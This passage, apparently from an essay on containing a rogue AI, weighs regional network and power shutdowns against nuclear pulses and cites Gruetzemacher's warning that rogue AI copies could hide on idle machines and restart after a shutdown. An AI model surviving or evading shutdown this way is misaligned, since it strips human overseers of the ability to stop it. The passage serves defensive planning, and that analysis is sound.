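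This is a good argument for preparing regional network cuts and power shutdowns, and for making hospitals and food supplies able to withstand them. It is a much weaker argument for nuclear pulses, which might miss the target computers, provoke a nuclear war, or destroy equipment that people need to fight the AI. Any of these could make the original disaster worse.

Gruetzemacher warns that copies of a rogue AI may survive a shutdown on idle machines and start running again when the power or network returns. Engineers would have to search or replace the affected machines before they could safely reconnect them, much as police had to look for the Islamic State's remaining cells.
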